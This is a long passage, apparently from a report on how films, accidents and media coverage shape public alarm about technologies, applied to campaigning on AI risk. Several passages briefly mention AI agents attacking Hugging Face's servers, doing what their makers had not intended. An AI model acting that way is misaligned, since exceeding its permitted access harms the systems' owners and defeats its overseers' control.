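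Some people think The Day After helped to end the Cold War. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that Reagan changed course before Gorbachev came to power, and that the film was one of several shocks in the autumn of 1983. Another was Able Archer, a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a nuclear attack.

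But in the same diary entry, Reagan resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent so that there would never be a nuclear war, a lesson the freeze campaigners would have hated. He went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against Soviet missiles. He had already announced the shield in March 1983, and had said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The film can't have given him either idea, although it may have made him feel the danger more keenly.

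Overpeck sees no immediate effect of *The Day After* on Reagan's foreign policy. The evidence for an effect is a diary entry about Reagan's mood and a change of tone three months later that had several other possible causes. The case that *WarGames* influenced policy is much stronger, since it led to a directive on computer security.

### Two causes in the same fortnight

In *The China Syndrome*, Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who is visiting a nuclear power plant when it nearly melts down, and the company tries to hide how serious the accident was. The film opened on 16 March 1979, twelve days before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

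In polls after the accident, fewer Americans supported building nuclear power plants. The film and the accident both came between these polls and earlier ones, so nobody can tell from the polls how much of the change was due to the film. Opposition had also been growing for several years.

Comparing people who saw the film with people who didn't wouldn't separate its effect from the accident's. News of the accident helped sell tickets, so anyone who went in April may have gone because they were already frightened. The film probably also changed how people understood the news. Reporters at Three Mile Island could show cooling towers but not what was happening inside the reactor, whereas anyone who had seen *The China Syndrome* had watched actors in a control room realise that the water was running out.

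If the film made the accident more frightening and the accident made the film more believable, part of the fear came from the combination. That part can't be divided between the film and the accident, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

*The China Syndrome* opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. A survey during those twelve days could have measured the effect of the film alone, but nobody had a reason to run one so quickly. The film's best-documented effect was on Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, who had the idea for *The Day After* when he saw *The China Syndrome*.

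### More worried but less convinced

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, and enormous storms bring on a new ice age within days. Scientists disagreed about how likely such a shutdown was, but none expected it to affect the climate that quickly.

Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, compared Americans who had seen the film with Americans who hadn't. Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) report in *No Fracking Way!* that the viewers were more likely to think of global warming as a threat and more willing to act on it. Self-selection could explain some of the difference, because people who worried about the climate had more reason to see the film. This is probably a smaller problem than it would be with a documentary, since many people watch disaster films for the spectacle.

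Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem in *Does tomorrow ever come?* by questioning the same people before and after the film. They approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, and about 300 filled in a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight afterwards. To hide their interest in the climate, the researchers also asked about AIDS, terrorism and poverty, and said they came from the University of East Anglia without mentioning its climate research centre.

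After the film, viewers were more worried about climate change and more eager to act on it, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events than they had before. Lowe and colleagues say that viewers had trouble separating the science from the fiction. Perhaps they had half believed in sudden disasters until they saw a film version, and then dismissed the whole idea as fiction. People can reject a film's plot and still be more worried about the climate in general.

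Films about killer robots could have the same effect. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues with pictures of the Terminator measured support for AI, which is closer to general concern than to belief in a particular outcome. A film could reduce that support by making people warier of AI and still leave them less inclined to believe that humans could lose control of it.

The Norwich study had no control group, and answering the same questions twice in an evening may have affected viewers' answers. The researchers also held focus groups a month later. Many viewers had wanted to act, but Lowe and colleagues concluded that the public lacked information about what it could do.

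### *An Inconvenient Truth* and the price of a clear conscience

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is mostly a lecture by Al Gore, the former US vice-president, on the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. It opened across the United States on 2 June 2006 and had earned about $20 million by the end of July. It later won an Oscar.

Between June and July 2006, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that human activity was warming the planet rose from 41% to 50%. People often give Al Gore's film An Inconvenient Truth some of the credit, but its ticket sales could directly account for less than a point and a half of the nine-point rise. At the average ticket price of about $6.50, $20 million in sales is about 3 million tickets, in a country of some 225 million adults, and the estimate assumes that every ticket went to a different adult who then changed their mind.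 News coverage of Gore's campaign could have influenced many people who never saw the film, but so could other events that summer, and some of the rise may be ordinary polling error.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, surveyed cinema-goers in one study and students in another. Watching *An Inconvenient Truth* increased their knowledge of what causes global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to cut their own emissions. Among the students, however, that willingness had not necessarily led to action a month later.

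Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied sales of carbon offsets and found that some people did act. An offset is a voluntary payment to a project that reduces emissions, such as a wind farm, to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit that sells offsets, gave him records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, with the date and the buyer's postal area for each. The film's distributor gave him a list of the 1,389 areas where cinemas had shown it.

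Areas near a cinema that showed the film were bound to differ from areas further away. They had more people and bought more offsets all year round. So Jacobsen didn't compare the two groups directly. He compared how much each changed when the film came out, a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (sales near cinemas in June and July ÷ usual sales near cinemas) ÷ (sales further away in June and July ÷ usual sales further away) − 1

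Suppose, with invented numbers, that areas within 10 miles of a cinema showing the film usually buy 100 offsets a month and areas further away buy 20. In June the nearer areas buy 180 and the others buy 24. Sales have risen by 80% near the cinemas, but also by 20% where the film was hard to see, for reasons that presumably applied everywhere. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the film raised sales near the cinemas by 50%.

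That is about what Jacobsen found. His estimates ranged from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model, and the effect seemed to be larger within five miles of a cinema than between five and ten. Before the film opened and after it left cinemas, the two groups of areas followed very similar trends. Any other cause would have to have increased sales near those cinemas in June 2006 and stopped when the film's run was ending.

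The method also helps address the objection that only people who already agreed with Gore's film went to see it. Offset sales rose near the cinemas, which would not have happened if the film had reached only people who would have bought offsets anyway. The effect may even have been larger in more conservative areas, although that difference could be due to chance.

The 50% rise amounted to only 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen roughly estimated that the whole industry sold 7,280 extra offsets, enough to cancel the annual emissions of about 5,500 households. That is about one offset for every 400 tickets. His result is consistent with Nolan's, because sales of a product that hardly anyone buys can rise by half even when nearly everyone who saw the film does nothing.

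The effect was also short-lived, weaker in August and September and gone by October. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, so people the film had convinced should have bought another in the summer of 2007, but there was no sign of this in sales. Carbonfund didn't send a reminder when an offset ran out, so some buyers may have forgotten to renew.

In the film, Gore did not ask viewers to buy offsets. His specific suggestions, such as changing a light bulb and driving less, appeared only during the closing credits, when some of the audience would have been leaving. Viewers who left worried had to find out about offsets on their own.

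### How *Gasland* got into town halls

Josh Fox's documentary *Gasland* (2010) is about hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release gas. In its best-known scenes, people who live near gas wells hold a flame to a running kitchen tap and the water catches fire. People disagreed about how often fracking contaminated drinking water, and in 2015 Vasi and colleagues wrote that nobody had conclusively proved fracking dangerous.

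They first studied the film's effect on national attention. *Gasland* reached millions of people when the cable channel HBO showed it in June 2010. In June and July, Americans searched Google for the film's title more often than for the word "fracking", and more than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June also mentioned the film. Interest in fracking was growing anyway as companies drilled more wells, but many people clearly first came across the word through the film.

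The film's view of the problem spread on Twitter but not in newspapers. After the HBO broadcast, "water" rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of the words in tweets about fracking, but fell from 2% to 1.1% in newspaper articles on the subject. Vasi and colleagues think this is partly because newspapers try to give both sides equal weight. *Gasland* helped to set the agenda for newspapers but didn't get them to adopt its framing.

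The second part of the study looked at local screenings. Fox and various community groups had shown the film in libraries, schools and small cinemas, and he gave the researchers a list. They covered all 3,322 towns and cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia, the states above a huge gas deposit called the Marcellus Shale. For each day from July 2010 to May 2013, they recorded whether there had been a screening within five miles, whether opponents of fracking held an event and whether the council passed a ban. They controlled for population, income, unemployment, politics, nearby gas wells and many other factors.

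Anti-fracking events were far more common on the day of a screening, but this isn't very informative, because campaigners might hold a rally and a screening together, and the calendar the researchers used may have listed some of the screenings themselves. Excluding the day of the screening, events took place at about 1.45 times the usual rate over the next two months (a coefficient of 0.375). Over four months, the rate was about 1.19 times the usual. The researchers found no effect much beyond four months.

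Towns that had more of these events were more likely to ban fracking. Towns near a screening were also more likely to ban it, but once the researchers took the events into account, that link was weaker and could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that the film worked mainly by bringing out protesters, who then pressured the council. More than 240 places in the region passed bans.

Campaigners chose where to show the film, and city councillors helped to organise screenings in New York and Pittsburgh, which suggests that some places were already leaning towards a ban. To address this, Vasi and colleagues compared towns that had screenings with similar towns that didn't, and still found more events in the two months afterwards. But they could match towns only on things they could measure, such as income and voting, and not on whether a town had a determined resident who would have organised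 it with or without a film. Fox could have settled the matter by offering free screenings to 200 towns and using a lottery to choose which half received them.

### Opinion, organised groups and leaders

A film can lead to policy changes in at least three ways. It can change what many people think, give an organised group something to recruit with, or affect someone with the power to act alone. The table gives the evidence for each.

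| Film | Mass opinion | Organised groups | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | No change in support for a freeze | Viewing parties and vigils, with no proof of lasting growth | Reagan was depressed, but the effect on policy is disputed |
| *The China Syndrome* | Impossible to separate from the accident | Impossible to separate from the accident | Inspired an ABC executive to make *The Day After* |
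| *The Day After Tomorrow* | More concern, less belief in extreme events | Not studied | Not studied |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | More concern among viewers, who were few | Not studied | Not studied |
| *Gasland* | More searches and tweets | More protests for up to four months | Councils passed bans after protests |

The evidence that these films had a lasting effect through mass opinion is poor. *The Day After* had an audience that no film about AI is likely to match, yet polls on a nuclear freeze didn't change. The two climate films made viewers more concerned, but the researchers measured this on the night of the viewing or soon afterwards.

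When researchers did survey viewers again later, the change had usually faded. Howell surveyed British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, three times. The film made them more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could make a difference. These effects had worn off 10 to 14 weeks later, though some viewers had changed their habits in the meantime. The audience was also unusual because it was already very worried about the climate before seeing the film.

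Reminders after a film seem to help. NAAEE's *The Connection Between Environmental Documentary Viewing and Conservation Behavior* summarises a study of students who watched an environmental documentary. Their commitment was highest just after the screening and then fell, most sharply among those who received no follow-up messages. Ten weeks later, only the groups that had received messages reported that their behaviour had improved. Facebook posts and help sheets worked about equally well. A campaign group with viewers' email addresses could send such reminders cheaply.

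*Gasland* produced the most durable result of the five, even though its effect on protest lasted no longer than that of *An Inconvenient Truth* on offsets. A ban stays in force until somebody repeals it, so a group that is angry for three months can win something that lasts for years. An offset runs out after twelve months, and the buyer then has to be persuaded again. Much of the influence of *The War Game* also came through an organised group, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which showed it at meetings.

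Films' effect on leaders is the hardest to study, because there are so few leaders and many other things also influence their decisions. A researcher can compare 3,322 towns, but can't observe what Reagan would have done if he hadn't watched *The Day After*.

### How AI differs

By 1983 most people knew what a mushroom cloud looked like, and many had seen photographs of Hiroshima, so Meyer only had to show the destruction happening in Kansas. Fox had an image that viewers could compare with what they saw in their own kitchens. Film-makers who want to show people losing control of AI have no such image except the Terminator, which is misleading. The attack on Hugging Face consisted of messages and computer logs, so Netflix had to give the agents voices.

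Viewers of the older films could also name an opponent and a remedy. Someone who was angry after *Gasland* could blame the drilling company and ask the local council to ban drilling. The nuclear freeze was a simple demand. The heads of AI companies, however, say they are worried too, and no town council can impose the remedies that address extinction most directly, such as an international halt. AI campaigners are more like the Norwich cinema-goers, who were keen to act but didn't know how.

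Data centres are AI's nearest equivalent to gas wells, and a documentary that toured towns where data centres are proposed might well lead to more local bans. But those bans, like the restrictions voters approved in 2026, would do little to make AI safer.

Disagreement among experts is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, whereas nobody seriously disputed what a nuclear bomb would do to Kansas City. But experts also disagreed about fracking, and *Gasland* still helped bring people out to protest.

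The study of *Gasland* also found that protests and bans were more common in towns with many non-profit organisations of all kinds, while the number of environmental groups made no clear difference. This suggests that the host of a screening need not specialise in the film's subject. That is encouraging for Tristan Harris, who hoped that people would watch *The AI Doc* with colleagues or a church group, since a town can have many churches and parents' associations but nobody who works on AI safety. The organisers would still need something to ask those people to do afterwards.

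*The AI Doc* was less lucky in its timing than *The China Syndrome*, which opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. *The AI Doc* opened 15 weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by then few cinemas were probably still showing it. Nobody can plan a release around an accident, but campaigners could have hired halls in July and shown the film again.

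## Why public alarm about a technology rises and fades

People usually lose interest in a danger soon after the event that drew their attention to it, so a campaigner who hired halls to screen *The AI Doc* after the attack on Hugging Face would have had to act quickly. Five theories offer explanations of why alarm about a technology rises and fades. Some are about fear and others are about attention, and the two can change independently. For example, someone can go ten years without thinking about nuclear power and still tell a pollster that they oppose a reactor.

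### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) explains why some technologies frighten people far out of proportion to the deaths they cause. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from caffeine to nerve gas, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair to the people it endangers. It scores high on "unknown" if it seems new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by scientists. On this account, people judge a hazard more by these qualities than by its death toll, and the more they dread it, the more they want governments to regulate it.

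Nuclear power is Slovic's best-known example. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard.

The same two groups of qualities appeared when researchers studied coronavirus and climate change in 2020. *Credible Threat* reports that perceived threat was linked to dread, and feeling informed about a risk was linked to believing that science understood it. People who saw a greater threat were also more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it. How soon the harm would come didn't fit reliably with either group, so it is unclear how the theory applies to a danger that may be decades away.

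Slovic's theory is good at explaining why people fear one hazard more than another, but it can't explain when alarm rises or fades, because the traits it relies on don't change with public attention. Radiation from a reactor is just as invisible, and an accident could be just as catastrophic, in a year when nobody is talking about nuclear power.

### An accident as a signal

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why a minor accident sometimes causes enormous alarm. In this account, scientists, reporters, campaigners and friends pass on news of the accident, each leaving out some details and stressing others. People then discuss what the accident means, decide whether to put up with the risk, and act. Their actions have consequences, such as lost sales or new rules, which can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

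For example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

In this theory, public alarm depends mostly on what people infer from an accident about the future. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond their families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology. Kasperson and colleagues mention that officials resigning on grounds of conscience can have a similar effect, because it suggests that managers are hiding something. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, so that he could speak freely about AI, could have had that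 effect.

The same process can make people less concerned than experts think they should be. In the 1980s the public showed relatively little concern about indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, all of which killed many people.

Experiments suggest that people change a warning as they pass it on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and came to stress the risk more. In Jagiello and Hills's own experiment, messages grew more negative as people passed them on, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the balanced original again did little to correct this.

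It is harder to test whether some accidents are stronger signals than others. If researchers call an accident a strong signal only after seeing that it caused alarm, the theory can never be proved wrong. They would have to rate accidents before seeing the public's reaction, then check which ones caused alarm. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they were offering a framework, and that it might not be able to predict public reactions.

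### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs was more interested in why attention fades. He divided the life of a public issue into five stages, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length.

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
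3. People realise that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some become discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention.
5. The issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals. Any agencies and laws created in the meantime usually survive.

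Smog is an example of the third stage. People want clean air until they realise that a lot of smog comes from cars, including their own.

Downs thought this cycle happens mostly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting in themselves. He expected public interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, partly because pollution is visible and affects nearly everyone.

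Later polls on the environment suggest he was right about attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reports that pollution largely disappeared from Americans' answers to open-ended questions about the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment lasted. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment* reports that in January 1996, 12% of respondents said air and water pollution was among the problems that concerned them most, compared with 47% for crime. By then the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency and laws on clean air and water, so the government could act on pollution even when it was not among most people's top concerns.

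The stages are harder to confirm. A graph of news coverage can show a rise and a fall, but not whether people lost interest because of the cost, because they were bored, or because the government had dealt with the worst of the problem.

### Whether more coverage means more opposition

The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed a simpler explanation. When reporters write more about a disputed technology, people see more stories about its risks and opposition grows, even if the stories give both sides. When coverage declines, so does opposition. Balanced stories might still frighten people because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Kasperson and colleagues cite Mazur's work on Three Mile Island and on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump. He argued that the huge volume of coverage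 had helped to define these issues as well as report them.

In 1994, Mazur told readers of the journal he edited that there was "considerable documentation" for the link between media coverage and public reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). But Gutteling (2005) pointed out in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* that Mazur had measured public reaction only indirectly, for instance by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Demonstrations also attract reporters, so protest could have caused the coverage. When Gutteling compared media content with public reactions to biotechnology, using data from an international project, he found no support for the hypothesis.

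Gutteling's result covers only one technology, so it doesn't refute Mazur's claim in general. But it does mean that nobody can assume heavy coverage of AI will turn people against the technology regardless of its content.

### A limited amount of worry, or of attention

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". They can worry only so much, so when a new threat arrives, they worry less about older ones. This seemed to happen in the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States as people worried about money.

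The coronavirus pandemic was a much stronger test, and most of the results went against the theory. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Their views on the seriousness of climate change barely changed. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% called it a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite. But attention to climate change did fall. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, and was lower in every month of the later period than in any month of the earlier one.

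*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as COVID-19 took up more attention in the United States, Italy and China, climate change got less, but people did not worry about it less. The paper concluded that people may have a limited amount of attention, but that there was little evidence for a limited amount of worry.

Some evidence still favours the original theory. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, although the effect weakened in 2021 and 2022. This may reflect what people chose to post more than how they felt. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews several other studies that found a fall in concern, including a small one in Norway during the pandemic.

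In a survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023, just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% of the whole sample were rather or very worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years. Without a survey from before the invasion, these figures can't show whether worry had fallen, but it had clearly not disappeared.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that between 2008 and 2020 climate change became a permanent worry for many British people. If they are right, a newer worry such as AI could be easier to displace.

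### Nuclear power from wonder to stalemate

Nuclear power has been through several rounds of enthusiasm and fear, so it is a good test of all five theories. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied four decades of its coverage in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns. They looked for "packages", their term for a central idea about nuclear power and the images and slogans that express it.

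Until the late 1960s, coverage of nuclear power almost always followed what Gamson and Modigliani called the "progress" package, in which nuclear weapons were terrifying but reactors would bring cheap electricity. When part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the accident got very little coverage. Journalists had no other story about reactors to fit it into. By the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, they had several. Environmentalists argued for solar power and conservation, consumer groups said the companies were not accountable to the public, and others complained that reactors cost too much. After the accident, cartoonists often used a more fatalistic package, "runaway", which presents nuclear power as a genie that people have let out of the bottle and can't put back. Many people now talk about AI in a similar way.

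The contrast between the two accidents is good evidence, though not conclusive, that an accident alarms people only if they already have a way to make sense of it. Three Mile Island was also more dramatic, with reporters passing on a warning during the crisis that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. Gamson and Modigliani also thought that people form opinions by combining the news with their own experience and popular wisdom, not from the news alone.

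In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian of physics Spencer Weart argues that people associated radioactivity with death rays, monsters and mad scientists decades before anyone built a bomb. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the 1963 treaty that stopped most above-ground nuclear tests, Americans paid much less attention to nuclear war, although the superpowers kept building missiles. Weart thinks some of the anxiety about war moved to reactors. This is hard to prove, since the environmental movement was growing at the same time and would probably have objected to reactors anyway.

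His history partly fits Downs's theory, because interest in the bomb collapsed while the danger remained. It also partly fits Slovic's, because reactors took on the qualities that made bombs so dreadful.

Orders for nuclear power stations in the United States had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people think ended their construction. Orders had peaked at nearly 50 a year in 1973–74, according to a pro-nuclear account from the Hoover Institution. High costs and slower growth in demand for electricity would have hurt the industry even without the accident. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* notes that after the accident companies ordered no new plants and cancelled many existing orders, even though most experts still supported the technology.

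Opinion was also more stable than the drama suggests. *Controversy and Politics* cites Mazur's finding that the accident turned few supporters of nuclear power into opponents. Support did fall in polls, but this is consistent with Mazur's finding if most of the change came from people who had no firm opinion. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, found that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks them to, and that about as many support it as oppose it.

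The rules introduced after 1979 lasted much longer than the public's interest, and so did the dread, at least among journalists. In March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami in Japan killed many thousands of people and disabled the Fukushima nuclear plant, Physics Today's *Science and the media* carried a complaint that American coverage was mostly about the reactors. Germany responded to Fukushima by deciding to close all its nuclear plants. In the United States, the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced plans in 2024 to restart it to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centres.

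### Why Europe stayed worried about modified food

Europeans' resistance to genetically modified food lasted, and it changed policy although nobody was known to have fallen ill from eating the food. Shoppers weren't hostile at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less for it than for ordinary purée, and it sold well.

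In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. That autumn, American ships began bringing genetically modified soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged his work flawed, but a dispute over it filled British newspapers in February 1999, and the big supermarkets spent that year removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

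The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. It also brought in strict labelling rules, which are still in force, and farmers in most of Europe grow no modified crops.

Slovic's theory explains much of this. The technology was new, its effects were invisible, and people couldn't avoid it once the soya was mixed. The theory of social amplification also accounts for the role of BSE, which had led people to distrust official reassurance about food. But American shoppers ate the same soya and mostly ignored the subject, so the qualities of the technology can't fully explain the alarm.

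Downs would have expected interest to fade when people saw what they would have to give up for a solution. But supermarkets could remove modified soya with almost no loss to shoppers, since it saved farmers money but was no tastier or noticeably cheaper in the shop. Once the rules were in place, opponents only had to stop governments from relaxing them. Removing AI products would be different, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice if they were gone.

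### Measuring attention to AI

One could describe a wave of attention to AI by how far it rose above the usual level and how long it took to fall halfway back. As an invented example, suppose newspapers normally publish 200 articles a week about catastrophic risk from AI, and publish 1,000 in the week of a big event. The wave is 800 articles high, so it has fallen by half when the weekly count drops to 600.

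No published series appears to give either number for the spring of 2023 or for July to September 2026. Anyone could produce a rough one from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a phrase. But Google sets the highest point in each chart to 100, so peaks can be compared only if they are in the same download. The choice of phrase also matters. Most searches for "AI" would come from people looking for a chatbot, while a narrower phrase such as "AI extinction" would miss people who searched for Hugging Face or for the name of a scientist they had just seen on the news.

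The open letter and the extinction statement also came ten weeks apart in 2023, and in 2026 Amodei published his essay less than eight weeks after OpenAI's notice about the break-in. If attention falls slowly, the second event in each pair would have come while people were still paying attention to the first, and a single figure for the fall would be misleading.

Most participants in Engagious's August 2026 focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, so alarm in July was probably low among the general public, however high it was among people who follow technology.

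### How the theories do on AI

| Theory | Prediction for AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity | People fear extinction most, and become calmer as they get used to AI | Extinction came last on Ipsos's list of dangers, and young people, the heaviest users, have grown more worried |
| Social amplification | A small accident in a poorly understood system causes wide alarm | AI companies reacted strongly to the Hugging Face attack, but polls show no clear jump |
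| Issue-attention cycle | Interest surges, then falls as people see the cost of acting | Concern has not fallen since 2023, and AI has never been near the top of the public's priorities |
| Quantity of coverage | Opposition rises and falls with the number of stories | Concern rose as coverage surged after ChatGPT, but no fall has followed |
| Limited attention | Other problems keep AI out of people's thoughts without making them less worried | Half of Americans are very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but fewer than a tenth name AI as a priority |

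Limited attention best explains how a majority can lean towards concern about AI year after year while hardly anyone mentions it. But polls would look the same if AI had never mattered much to most people, even without other concerns competing for their attention. To separate the two explanations, pollsters could check whether more people mention AI when petrol prices fall and fewer when they rise.

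Slovic's theory fails most clearly in its claim that familiarity calms people. He could fairly answer that using a chatbot makes people familiar with chatbots, not with an AI system that escapes human control. But then his theory should predict more fear of extinction than of job loss, and the polls show the reverse. Perhaps many people don't dread extinction from AI because they can't picture it or don't believe in it, whereas his respondents in the 1980s could easily believe in a reactor accident.

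Downs's theory may have failed only because it is too early to apply it. The public has never been as alarmed about extinction from AI as it was about terrorism in 2001, so the issue could still be in his first stage, when experts worry and few others do. But YouGov's September poll suggests that many people want both a slowdown and a lead over China. This resembles Downs's third stage, because these people have noticed that slowing down could mean giving up that lead and haven't decided whether to accept that.

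The Hugging Face attack should have been a powerful signal of risk, because the agents did something their makers hadn't intended in a system that few people understand. Amodei and others in the industry received that signal, but much of the public never did. This points to the stage that Kasperson and colleagues call filtering, when people ignore most of the information that reaches them.

### Does the public need an accident first?

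People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an accident that does visible but limited damage and makes everyone take the larger danger seriously. Some expect that only such an accident will have this effect. They can cite Three Mile Island and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made terrorism Americans' top concern. In both cases, years of warnings from specialists had achieved much less.

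Genetically modified food is the best counterexample to the idea that public alarm requires an accident, because Europeans turned against it without one. Someone who holds that idea could reply that BSE (mad cow disease) was the accident, even though it occurred in a different part of the food industry. The nuclear freeze campaign is harder to explain as a response to an accident. It drew huge crowds in 1982, 37 years after nuclear weapons were last used in war, though the marchers had the example of Hiroshima.

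An accident is not always enough to alarm the public, either. When the Fermi reactor partially melted down, Americans hardly noticed. Most people in the focus groups had missed the Hugging Face attack too, but they took the danger more seriously once someone explained it to them. This suggests that campaigners waiting for an accident would do better to explain the danger now, so that people recognise the accident when it comes. The kind of harm may also matter, since the Hugging Face attack hit a company's servers and killed nobody.

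Waiting for an accident is also risky because the first one that everyone notices could be too large to recover from, if researchers who expect a sudden loss of control are right. A smaller accident might lead to the wrong remedy. After an attack by AI agents, a government might spend more on cybersecurity, as Reagan's did after *WarGames*, but not regulate the training of more capable systems.

### Warnings that seem not to come true

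In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, banks, power companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the Year 2000 problem had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

The millennium bug caused a hospital computer in Sheffield that hadn't been properly fixed to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics of the repairs pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrected versions that companies had written for American customers. The repairs probably prevented a lot of damage, but some of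 the money was probably wasted.

If governments restrict AI and prevent a catastrophe, the same dispute could follow, because nobody will be able to show the public a disaster that didn't happen. The ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut the chemicals responsible, and measurements have since shown the layer slowly recovering. People could see evidence of the damage before governments acted and of the improvement afterward.

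One well-known warning about AI already looks like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution rather than a prediction, but few people remember a warning in that much detail. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous.

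Researchers who study emergencies disagree about how much false alarms matter. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded in 1990 that people keep responding to warnings if someone explains why the last one was a false alarm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, which suggests that residents there had stopped taking shelter. A tornado warning, however, expires within an hour or so, and people can then see whether it was right.

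Most warnings about extinction from AI have no date, so no missed deadline can prove them wrong. But people who have heard for ten years that disaster is coming may stop listening, even if they never decide that the claim is false. A warning with a date attracts more attention but carries a greater risk of ridicule. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one possible course of events, but if 2028 arrives and people are still in charge, many of those who watched the video will remember the year in the title.
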